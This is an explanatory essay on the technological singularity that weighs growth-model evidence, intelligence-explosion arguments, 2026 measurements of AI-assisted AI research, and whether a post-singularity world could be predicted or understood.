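Roodman's theoretical argument is stronger than his model's fit to the historical data. The standard growth model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, produces the steady growth economists usually expect only because it assumes that technology improves at a steady rate, whatever happens in the rest of the economy. If people can also invest in technology, the model becomes unstable.

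Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so the next generation adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples, from two to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36.

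The growth rate rises in this example partly because output turns into more workers. That describes most of history fairly well, but it describes rich countries today poorly. For the old acceleration to resume, something else would have to do what population growth once did. Alexander and Roodman both suggest AI, which might let people turn money into researchers.

Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed this literature in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, doubted that a model with one variable and a few constants could capture ten thousand years of economic history. He mostly tested the claim that the growth rate had been proportional to output, which means e = 1, and rejected it. In the discussion that followed, Roodman objected that any e above zero sends output to infinity, so rejecting e = 1 leaves the main question open. But Roodman conceded that growth might well have accelerated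 in separate episodes, possibly all of them in the past, and that "the data are so bad" that sophisticated mathematics may add little to verbal argument.

He also pointed out that an episodic view like Hanson's does not make a singularity less likely. If each growth mode is over a hundred times faster than the last, the one after next might come within days and double the economy in seconds. A long enough series of such steps also reaches infinity in a finite time.

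Roodman does not expect output to become infinite, and reads the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, his simulated economy shot upwards and then collapsed. His reading seems reasonable. Growth in world output has sped up enormously over ten thousand years, and nobody has a very good explanation of why growth in the richest countries has been so steady for the last two hundred. We can't tell from the data whether that steadiness is temporary or will last, and we certainly can't use them to predict the date of a break.

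### Kurzweil's milestones and Modis's S-curve

Kurzweil calls his long exponential trend the law of accelerating returns. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes how he uses the law to argue that the singularity is inevitable. He expects AI to be able to do everything a human can by 2029. He says that merging with AI will have multiplied human intelligence a billionfold by 2045.

Kurzweil's evidence includes the falling price of computing and a graph in which milestones in the history of the universe, life and technology come closer and closer together. If each gap between milestones is a fixed fraction of the one before, the gaps add up to a finite time, as the doubling times of the hyperbolic curve do. So a trend that is exponential when plotted milestone by milestone implies infinitely many milestones before a certain date. Kurzweil said that growth rates would stay finite, but on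 this reading his graph implies that they would not.

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis was well placed to criticise the graph because he had compiled most of its data. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) reports that the data came from two of his own articles, which used fourteen lists of milestones. Two of these lists were not independent of the rest. One had come to him without dates, so he added them himself, and the other consisted of his own guesses. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, an average of thirteen of the others, and presented all fifteen as independent sources.

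Modis objected that the lists of milestones depended on one another and that Kurzweil had neither checked them nor estimated their errors. People sometimes summarize this as a complaint that the milestones are hand-picked, which is a different problem but also a real one. Historians know far more about the last few centuries than about the Stone Age, so almost any list of great events will cluster near the present, whether or not change has accelerated.

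Modis's second objection was that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever, and that what looks like an exponential is the early part of an S-curve. The difference becomes obvious fairly late. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculated that when a quantity has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is still only 15 per cent higher. Using this as a guide, he concluded that a trend could still grow about tenfold once it began to affect society seriously, far too little for Kurzweil's forecasts.

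Modis counted the spread of the Internet and the decoding of the human genome as one milestone, which he dated to 1995. The exponential trend predicted further milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but Modis, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, found none. Starting from 1995, the gaps between these dates roughly halve each time, so if the halving had continued, there would have been infinitely many milestones by the early 2020s. By contrast, his S-curve put the first milestone after 1995 at about 2033.

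This counts against the exponential trend in the milestones, but it supports the S-curve less strongly than Modis believed. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis now counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the next milestone, fifteen years later than the exponential forecast and ten years earlier than his own. With that milestone included, his curve puts the peak of change at about the present and the following milestone in 2050–52.

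Modis's method leaves a lot of room for choice. He treats his main milestones as equally important and calculates the complexity each one added by dividing this fixed importance by the time until the next. His measure of complexity therefore depends only on how close together the chosen events are. He acknowledges that the choice is subjective and wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates to offset this, but the data he added for the 2025 paper also include 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. He supports the new curve partly with an R² of 0.985, although in 2006 he rightly objected that Kurzweil's R² values did not prove a good fit.

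S-curves have also been unreliable guides elsewhere. World population did bend away from its explosive path, much as Modis says. But he also cited cumulative US oil production as an excellent example of an S-curve. On that curve, yearly output should have kept falling, but fracking has raised it to record levels. In 2012 he wrote that Internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72 per cent of the population. About nine in ten Americans now use it. Growth must surely slow eventually, because every physical process has limits, but a curve fitted to the early data often puts the ceiling in the wrong place, and a new S-curve can begin where another ends.

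Alexander Chislenko, who took part in the 1998 debate, raised a more basic doubt about all such extrapolations. He had once worked out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. Chislenko remembered people plotting the population explosion, then energy consumption after population growth slowed, then expansion into space. By 1998 they were plotting computer memory and speed. He argued that people at any time pay most attention to the quantities that are about to peak, because these are the most impressive trends of the day. All of history then looks like preparation for the explosion of that one quantity, and everyone forgets they were just as excited about a different one before.

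Von Foerster's paper is an almost perfect example, since population growth peaked eight years after it appeared. But computing power has kept growing very fast in the 28 years since Chislenko wrote, so a fashionable trend will not necessarily peak soon. His remark is more useful as a warning about how people choose what to plot. A writer who searches many trends and picks the fastest-rising one will find an explosion in almost any period.

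### Nordhaus's tests

Even if computing power keeps growing, the economy as a whole need not speed up. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, made this point with a model and tested it on American data. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2014. But people need goods such as food as well as computing, and production also needs labour, energy and materials. Whether growth speeds up depends on how easily computers and software can replace these other goods and inputs.

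Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, firms replace the expensive input so readily that the cheap one takes a growing share of total spending. If it is below one, the cheap input's share shrinks, and the scarce inputs increasingly limit growth. The economist William Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant supply of labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth is unremarkable for decades, then soars after about 70 years. It accelerates even though capital improves at a constant rate, because the improving capital makes up a steadily larger share of the economy.

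Nordhaus defined an economic singularity as growth above 20 per cent a year and ran six tests of whether the United States was heading towards one.

| What should be happening | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous: estimates are close to one |
| Productivity growth rising | No: it peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014 |
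| Capital's share of income rising | Yes, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No: the overall ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Yes, but still a small share |
| Rapid productivity growth that official statistics miss | No broad sign of it outside the computing industries |

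Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near. Even the two positive results implied a distant date. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital receives about 80 per cent of all income. If capital's share keeps rising at its recent rate, the United States would reach that level in about 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share.

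The negative tests are more convincing than the dates. If the economy were already following the model, productivity growth should have been rising, and it clearly was not. The dates come from extending recent trends in a straight line, but in the model the changes speed up as the economy approaches the singularity, so if the model is right, the dates are too late. The data also stop at about 2015, before the recent rapid progress in AI, so the tests cannot show whether that progress has changed any of the trends.

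Nordhaus's tests would detect a singularity that builds up gradually as computers take over more of the economy. They would be of little use for predicting one that starts when somebody first builds a superhuman mind, because the statistics might look normal until then. Vinge described the second kind, so past growth, whether slow or accelerating, is only weak evidence about whether his singularity will happen.

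## Whether superhuman intelligence would make change abrupt

Since past growth is such weak evidence, Vinge's case for speed has to rest on an argument about the minds themselves.

### Faster simulation

Animals can adapt to new problems, but Vinge thought they often do so no faster than natural selection works. A species tests a variation by living with it, so every test takes at least a generation. People can simulate the results of an action in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection would. Vinge expected machines to run such simulations much faster still, and thought this would make the future as different from the human past as people are from other animals.

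The analogy explains why thinking often beats trial and error, but a simulation is limited by the knowledge that goes into it. Someone who knows the rules of chess can test a strategy without a board, but predicting whether a new drug harms the liver may require facts about livers that nobody has yet discovered. In that case, the drug has to be tested in the real world, which takes as long as the physical processes involved. The effect of faster minds on the pace of history therefore depends on what share of problems need such tests.

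Alexander Chislenko raised another difficulty in the 1998 debate. If engineers can already model the mind of a small insect, he wrote, then a million times more memory and processing speed forty years later will give them only "a lot of very fast insects". Better minds also require better designs, which someone has to find.

### Good's loop as a set of premises

In I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, the machines find the designs themselves. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's reasoning as an argument with three premises:

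1. People will create AI that at least equals human intelligence.
2. If they do, AI that surpasses every human will follow soon.
3. If that happens, superintelligence will follow soon. Chalmers means a mind that exceeds the cleverest person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse.

If all three premises are true, superintelligence will come. Chalmers added to each the condition that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. Disasters might stop them, they might not want to create others, or someone might deliberately prevent it. He thought the explosion would most likely fail because of a lack of motivation or active prevention.

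Chalmers gave a separate argument for the third premise, which contains the loop. Suppose the first machine to surpass all humans is more intelligent than its creators by some amount, δ. If every machine that surpasses its creator by δ can create another that surpasses it by δ, the machines form an endless sequence, and enough steps of δ will add up to superintelligence.

Whether superhuman intelligence would make change abrupt depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that greater intelligence brings at least a matching gain in the ability to design intelligence. He recognised that returns might diminish instead, so that a 10 per cent improvement led to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. These gains could continue for ever, but together they would make the machines only about 21 per cent more intelligent. Chalmers found the thesis fairly plausible but said little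 in its defence. When 27 authors commented on his paper for a journal, he was mildly disappointed that none concentrated on the thesis.

Even if every premise is true, Chalmers's argument doesn't establish that change would be abrupt. He let "soon" mean within decades, so superintelligence could arrive over most of a century. To argue for faster change, he also assumed that the machines would run on hardware much faster than brains.

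Yudkowsky gave the simplest form of the argument from speed in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and computers as capable as people take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Chalmers treated this separately as a "speed explosion" and pointed out that it could happen without any increase in intelligence other than speed, so in Vinge's terms it would produce only weak superhumanity.

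### When each step is harder than the last

Hanson's main objection in 1998 was that this kind of reasoning depends on the task staying equally hard as the designer improves. He described an engineer whose job is to make itself 1 per cent smarter. If the job never gets harder, the engineer's intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so later years of schooling add less to what a student can do. Average IQ scores rose steadily during the twentieth century but did not accelerate. Computers helped engineers design chips for decades without speeding up Moore's law; Hanson wrote that "while engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

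A simple series puts this in figures. Suppose each generation of minds works s times as fast as the one before, and each step of improvement takes d times as much work as the last. If the first generation, numbered 0, needs T years for its step, generation n needs

T·(d/s)^n

years. The table uses s = 2 and T = 10, so every generation works twice as fast as the previous one and the first step takes ten years.

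| Step | Years if d = 1 | Years if d = 2 | Years if d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Third | 2.5 | 10 | 22.5 |
| Fourth | 1.25 | 10 | 34 |
| Tenth | 0.02 (one week) | 10 | 384 |
| First ten together | 20 | 100 | 1,133 |

With d = 1 the work never gets harder, and infinitely many steps fit into 20 years. This is Yudkowsky's speed explosion with a longer first step. With d = 2 the extra speed exactly offsets the extra difficulty, so minds double in speed every ten years, which is growth of about 7 per cent a year. With d = 3 each step takes half as long again as the last. Superhuman minds still appear, and both of Vinge's points from 1998 could be true, but their arrival would not set off runaway acceleration.

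The series has a finite total whenever d is smaller than s, and that total is T·s/(s − d) years. The total can still be long. If d were 1.9, infinitely many steps would take 200 years, and the first ten alone would take 80. Someone who predicts an abrupt change therefore has to show that d is well below s or that the first step is quick, as well as that the loop can sustain itself.

Hanson was almost certainly right that d is greater than 1. His examples are less helpful for judging how d compares with s, because schooling and design software never made one generation of engineers think twice as fast as the last. d could also change along the way. Suppose it is 1 through the sixth step, which takes under four months, and 3 after that. The steps then get longer, but eight more pass before one takes over ten years, and the minds that take that step work about 16,000 times as fast as the first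 generation. In that case, diminishing returns would have set in too late to prevent a break.

On the mailing list, Hanson raised two historical problems for any simple link between the speed of thought and the speed of progress. Economic growth had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century with little effect on growth. The programmer Hal Finney replied that computers might simply have been too small a part of the world's total thinking power to matter yet. If their power kept growing at the same rate, they would make up most of that total within a few decades. Hanson answered that even then the economy might double only every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge. But it would mean growth of about 41 per cent a year, twice what Nordhaus later required for an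 economic singularity.

### Money, experiments and other people

Max More, a philosopher and leading transhumanist, accepted in 1998 that people would build human-level AI and could then speed it up. He doubted that much would follow quickly, because even very fast minds would have to run experiments, wait for the results, and get slower minds to cooperate with them. More pointed out that human cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not yet produced anything smarter.

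He was even more doubtful that a superhuman mind would transform the world overnight, writing, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." Such a mind would need plenty of money and would have to work through companies and other organisations at roughly their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before the benefits began to show in productivity, because they first had to reorganise their work.

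More's argument is strongest for a single superhuman mind that has to persuade everyone else to help. It is weaker if people can copy the mind, because a million copies could form their own organisations, which would not have to wait for human committees. More considered the case of millions of very fast minds of human quality, and expected "impressively swift improvements" but no radical break.

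The bottleneck argument puts a number on this. If a fraction f of the work can't go any faster and the rest becomes k times as fast, the whole becomes

1/(f + (1 − f)/k)

times as fast. With f = 0.1, making the rest ten times as fast speeds up the whole about 5.3 times, and making it a hundred times as fast brings the figure to 9.2. Even infinitely fast minds could not get past ten.

The bound prevents the runaway. Suppose that one year of every step goes on building factories or waiting for experiments, and that only the other nine years shrink. With s = 2 and d = 1, the steps take 10, 5.5, 3.25 and 2.1 years, and approach one year each. The pace of progress therefore levels off at ten times the original, which closely resembles More's Surge.

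A tenfold increase is still large, however. If an economy growing by 3 per cent a year grew ten times as fast, it would grow by 30 per cent a year and double in under three years. The slow tenth might also shrink, because a cleverer scientist may need fewer experiments to settle a question and can run many at once. But more intelligence cannot speed up some processes, such as the growth of a child or the effects of a drug over twenty years.

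Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, made a similar point in mathematical terms, writing that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He meant that friction of some kind always appears, whether from breakdowns and power failures or from the anger of people left behind, on whom any breakaway group would depend for its physical needs. Vinge thought the breakaway group would soon have its own infrastructure, and he suspected that some barriers people regard as immovable are misconceptions.

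Benford was right about the mathematics, but a resistive term may remove the infinity and leave the break. Take a quantity x that starts at 1 and follows

dx/dt = 0.01·x²·(1 − x/1000)

where t is in years. Without the bracket, growth would be hyperbolic and x would become infinite after 100 years. With it, x can never pass 1,000. But x takes about 90 years to grow from 1 to 10, and then only about ten more to reach 500, by which time it is growing at a rate of 250 per cent a year. This curve is smooth and finite throughout, and people living through that last decade would surely call it abrupt.

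### Thorstad's case for doubt

The philosopher David Thorstad collected the arguments against rapid growth in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it: good ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks slow progress, resources and physical laws impose limits, and more computing power brings disappointingly small gains in intelligence.

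The first of these four is Hanson's objection with better data. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to over forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteen-fold, and companies made up the difference by spending far more.

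An eighteen-fold rise in research effort over the whole period would not prevent a speed explosion. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, there were about 21 doublings, and each needed only about 14 per cent more research than the last. In the series this is d = 1.14, and with that value Yudkowsky's loop would take 4.7 years instead of four. Moore's law did not explode because people did most of the research, and people don't think twice as fast when their chips double in speed. So the figures support Thorstad's claim that ideas get harder to find, but they don't show what happens when the researchers run on the chips. Even then, chip factories would take time to build, and the bottleneck bound would apply.

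For his last reason, Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in each. This is good evidence that computing power is a poor stand-in for intelligence. Thorstad notes that the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

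But whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, on which each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers, on the other side of the debate, had noticed that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for another, such as the logarithm of the first. Neither side has really said which measure matters for what happens in the world, though both need to.

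Thorstad then objects that Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with one example, Alan Turing, whose modest advantage in design ability over other people supposedly made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. The example is evidence about the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and it is doubtful that Turing's advantage was modest. Bostrom gave a more detailed argument, in which the rate of improvement equals the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving the system. Thorstad accepts some of Bostrom's examples of easy improvements, such as training a system on more data, but finds no reason to think they would continue for long enough.

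Some critics replied that diminishing returns don't settle the matter, because research effort can grow faster than the difficulty. Better AI might mean more researchers as well as faster ones, and economists have shown that hyperbolic growth is possible even when returns to research diminish strongly. In the series, s can therefore be larger than d even when d is well above 1. The critics also complained that Thorstad had failed to distinguish a sudden takeoff from a slower one that still accelerates.

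The reply is correct, and Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. But it shows only that an explosion is possible, not that it is likely. Thorstad seems right that Chalmers and Bostrom did not show that s would stay above d for many generations, though he has not shown that it wouldn't. His paper shifts the burden of proof, and anyone who starts out less sceptical than he does can reasonably remain so.

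### Measurements of AI research in 2026

For most of this debate, machines did very little of the research that produced better machines, so nobody could observe either number. By 2026 they were doing enough of it for people to start measuring.

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its three measurements, none of them a direct measure of pace, are the share of AI research and development that AI carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

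*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the technology site IT Home, describes how Anthropic measured the role of its model, Claude, in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, and Claude investigated how people and AI had done them. A separate Claude evaluator then graded each kind of task on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude was leading about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and at least collaborating on over 90 per cent, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

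That is a very fast rise, though it would be more convincing if someone other than Claude had done the grading. It also implies a smaller speedup than it may seem to. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup has to come from the work that people and AI do together.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees to estimate how fast the company's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many capability tests, the models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses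 gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the tests mostly involve tasks with clear answers, which are closer to chess than to the drug trial. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

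Writers disagree about how much research speeds up when researchers work faster. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress through higher productivity would take a boost about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this estimate, and guesses that progress would double if the staff worked about five times as fast. Under the bottleneck formula, that guess means that about three-eighths of the work can't speed up, which would limit the total speedup to less than threefold. The formula may be too strict, because a company can rearrange its work around whatever is slow.

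The amount of code written is a particularly poor measure of how much research has sped up, because when code becomes easier to write, people write more of it for ideas that would not have been worth the effort before. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that a large rise in the amount of code overstates the speed-up in research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis.

Progress can also speed up without AI accelerating its own research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The speedup began in April 2024, around the time companies developed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and began to rely more on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. AI was doing little AI research then,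 so the speedup probably came from a good idea that people had.

METR's doubling may be another one-time gain, this time from AI. Hanson warned in 1998 that a single improvement in thinking produces a single jump in output and doesn't by itself raise the rate of growth afterwards. In a runaway, each doubling of the pace would make the next one take less time. Anthropic's figures cover about one year of faster progress, which is too short to show whether that is happening.

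## Whether the world after the singularity can be predicted or understood

A faster pace would not by itself make the future unintelligible. Vinge's case for that depended on the minds that would be in charge. At different times he called their world unknowable, unimaginable and beyond our understanding, as though these were the same thing. They are at least three claims:

- Forecasting: people today cannot say what will happen after the singularity.
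- Understanding: people could not follow what posthuman minds think and do, even if someone explained it to them.
- Imagining: people cannot picture what it would be like to live as a posthuman.

Predicting something, understanding it and knowing what it is like to be it are different abilities, and people or animals can have one without the others. Meteorologists understand the atmosphere well but cannot predict whether it will rain on a particular day next month. A dog may know fairly accurately when its owner comes home from work without knowing what work is. Biologists can explain how a bat hunts by echo and predict where it will turn, but the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that this does not tell them what it is like to be a bat.

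### The opaque wall

Vinge ran into this problem early, while writing fiction. In 1966 he published "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee whose link to a computer makes it far more intelligent. He proposed a sequel about the first human to get the same treatment. John W. Campbell, who edited the magazine *Analog*, told him that no one, including Vinge, could write that story.

By 1993 Vinge thought the whole profession was in this position. "Hard" science-fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set the unknowable millions of years away, but when they extrapolated carefully they now found it was close. Even interplanetary empires now seemed a subject for posthumans only, as galactic ones might have seemed before. Vinge expected people in other creative work to have the same difficulty.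 He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to produce spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible.

The wall that novelists describe is weak evidence about whether the posthuman world can be forecast. A novelist doesn't need to forecast correctly, because a story only has to be plausible, but readers must be able to follow the events and imagine the characters' lives. An economist might make a sound prediction about that world that is too general to be useful to a novelist.

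Writers can also create characters cleverer than themselves. Conan Doyle could spend a week on a deduction that Sherlock Holmes makes in a second. But this only makes the character think faster, so it works for weak superhumanity and not for the strong kind.

### Goldfish and flatworms

Vinge's main argument was a comparison with animals. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described events after the singularity as being as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". He added that this, almost by definition, made long-term thinking impractical in any future with a singularity. In a 2008 interview, he told Orban that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing.

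A flatworm can't forecast an opera, understand one or imagine enjoying one. The comparison therefore doesn't show which of these failures people would share.

Animals also have some success in dealing with people. On the mailing list in 1998, Hal Finney wrote that insects probably understand nothing, so it makes little sense to ask whether they understand humans. He asked instead whether the simple model of the world that evolution has built into an insect still works when humans are around. It often does. A butterfly avoids large animals, which saves it from some people with nets, and lice and cockroaches thrive around people. Finney concluded that people might get some simple facts about posthumans right without coming close to understanding their thoughts. This is a fair point about forecasting, but a simple model can still miss serious dangers, as a cockroach's model of people leaves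 out insecticide.

The comparisons also assume a single scale, with flatworms near the bottom, people further up and posthumans above them. Kevin Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge for *Wired*, later argued on his blog *The Technium* that this ladder of intelligence is a myth, like the old ranking of animals from inferior to superior that Darwin's theory replaced. Hanson had made a similar objection in 1998, when he wrote that the sciences of mind treat intelligence as having many dimensions. If Kelly and Hanson are right, it isn't clear what it would mean for a mind to be as far above ours as ours is above a goldfish's. But giving up the single scale doesn't make posthumans easier to understand, because a mind that differs from ours along many dimensions could be stranger than one that is higher on the same scale.

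### What people could forecast

Bostrom thought people underestimated how strong the claim of total unpredictability is. It means that people know little about the world after the singularity and have no way of finding out more. If people believed this, Bostrom wrote, they would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not predict the results of any of their actions.

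This shows that Vinge was inconsistent, but not that the claim is false, since people may want to steer events and still have no way of doing it. In his 1993 paper, he told readers that they had the freedom to set the initial conditions and make things happen in less harmful ways, which they could do only if they could foresee some of the effects. Vinge partly saw the difficulty. He compared the singularity to an avalanche that small things can start, and admitted that it might not be clear which small action would be the right one.

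The belief that the future is unknowable may also do harm long before any singularity. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, has noted that people who treat events a few decades away as unknowable, rather than just unknown, start to glorify speed and to see behaviour they might once have called reckless as a virtue.

Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents were competing, he thought some of their behaviour would be predictable from economics. And because people would create or become the first superintelligence, he thought their values would probably become its values and shape the world. He called this the track hypothesis.

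The prediction about space depends least on knowing what posthumans want, because matter and energy are useful for almost any purpose. The prediction about values is much less reliable. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would end up with unintended values only if its creators made a serious mistake. He found it hard to see why anybody would build, for example, a mind whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. But people might well make a serious mistake with a technology they had never used before, and nobody could forecast the result without knowing which mistake they would make.

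Astronomy provides a weak test. In 1995 Vinge told Kelly that the singularity might explain Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other intelligent life in a universe that seems to have had plenty of room and time for it. He suggested that civilisations past their own singularity are too strange for us to interact with. Bostrom disagreed, because he expected such civilisations to expand visibly. The fact that nobody has seen one expanding doesn't refute Bostrom, since there may be no other civilisations within range, and the light from a sphere expanding at nearly the speed of light would reach us only shortly before the sphere did. It doesn't support Vinge much either, and he wrote in 1998 that the paradox would be better explained if intelligence tends to destroy itself.

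The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and argued that prediction requires only a reason to think some possible futures more likely than others, not certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but a sensible forecaster would have thought it very likely. By this standard, people can predict something about the posthuman world if they can rule anything out, and Nielsen thought they could rule out a good deal.

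Several of his examples come from physics. According to special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so faster-than-light signalling is very probably impossible, even for posthumans. In 1982 physicists used facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. So people can discover new limits on posthuman technology without discovering new physics.

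Nielsen's other main example comes from computer science. In the Succinct Circuit Value problem, a short description specifies an enormous logic circuit, and the task is to find the circuit's output. A description a few hundred symbols long can specify a circuit with more parts than the Earth has atoms. Theorists have proved that no conventional computer can solve every case efficiently. Nielsen wrote that they had also proved this for quantum computers, but in 1998 that was only a widely held conjecture. The result for conventional computers is enough for his argument, because it holds however clever the computer's designer is.

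Vinge recalled once suggesting that after the singularity people might be able to attain any goal that a human can state and objectively measure, a bold prediction about a supposedly unknowable world. He agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that would stay out of reach.

These limits rule out some actions by posthumans, but they leave a vast range of possible futures open and give little help in predicting which one will happen. Nielsen wasn't sure that people could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop, though these make up most of what historians write about.

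Yudkowsky has pointed out that if you could predict every move of a much stronger chess player, you would play as well as that player does. Yet anyone can predict that the stronger player will win. People may likewise be able to forecast what a superhuman mind will achieve without being able to forecast how, but only if they know its goals. Posthumans would not have a goal fixed by rules, as chess players do, so the forecast still depends on the values that Bostrom hoped their creators would give them.

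### Whether people could follow an explanation

Hanson's main disagreement with Vinge was about understanding. He thought goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, and that the size of the gap has little to do with it. He wrote that the best theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between restricted systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. In his view, humans became general systems when they acquired language, and posthumans, though perhaps far more capable, would be general systems too. He saw little reason to think that any new concepts their minds required would be impossible to explain to us.

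He added that groups of people already understand things that no single person does. Damien Sullivan, another of the 1998 commentators, mentioned the Boeing 747, which supposedly nobody fully understands, although the company that builds it evidently understands it well enough.

The part of this argument about computation rests on solid mathematics. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single simple machine can carry out any computation that any other such machine can, given enough time and memory. A patient person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same. But if a mind performs 10^15 steps a second and a person works through them at one step a second, one second of the mind's thinking would take the person about 32 million years. Even then, carrying out the steps isn't the same as understanding them. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with his example of a man who knows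 no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook.

The physicist David Deutsch went further than Hanson in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argued that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replied that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If people lack something that no such aid could supply, part of the world is inexplicable to us, and Deutsch considered this no better than an appeal to the supernatural. He concluded that other minds could surpass ours only in speed and memory, not in their way of thinking. This conclusion allows what Vinge called weak superhumanity but rules out strong superhumanity.

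If Deutsch is right, the goldfish comparison fails. But his argument has a gap, because adding memory to a computer does not add it to the person who is trying to understand. When mathematicians proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any flat map, they used a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians understand the strategy of the proof, but nobody holds all the cases in mind. A posthuman plan might have millions of interdependent parts and no short strategy to summarize it. People could check any part and still not understand the plan as a whole.

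However, Turing's result is about computation, and nobody has proved anything similar about explanation. People would not have been able to find an explanation that no human could grasp, so Deutsch cannot support his view by pointing out that nobody has met one.

Deutsch holds that nobody can predict the content of future knowledge, because predicting it would mean already having it. People in 1900, for example, had not thought of nuclear power or the Internet at all, so they had no view on how likely either was. Deutsch therefore agrees with Vinge that the distant future is largely unforeseeable, but for a reason that has always applied, so he does not think the singularity would make the future unpredictable in a new way.

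### What a posthuman life would be like

Bostrom almost entirely conceded that we cannot imagine posthuman experience. Even if people knew that posthumans would arrange the universe to contain as much pleasure as possible, they would not know how those extremely blissful experiences felt. In this sense, he wrote, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. But he denied that this would stop ordinary humans from usefully predicting much of how posthumans behave and think.

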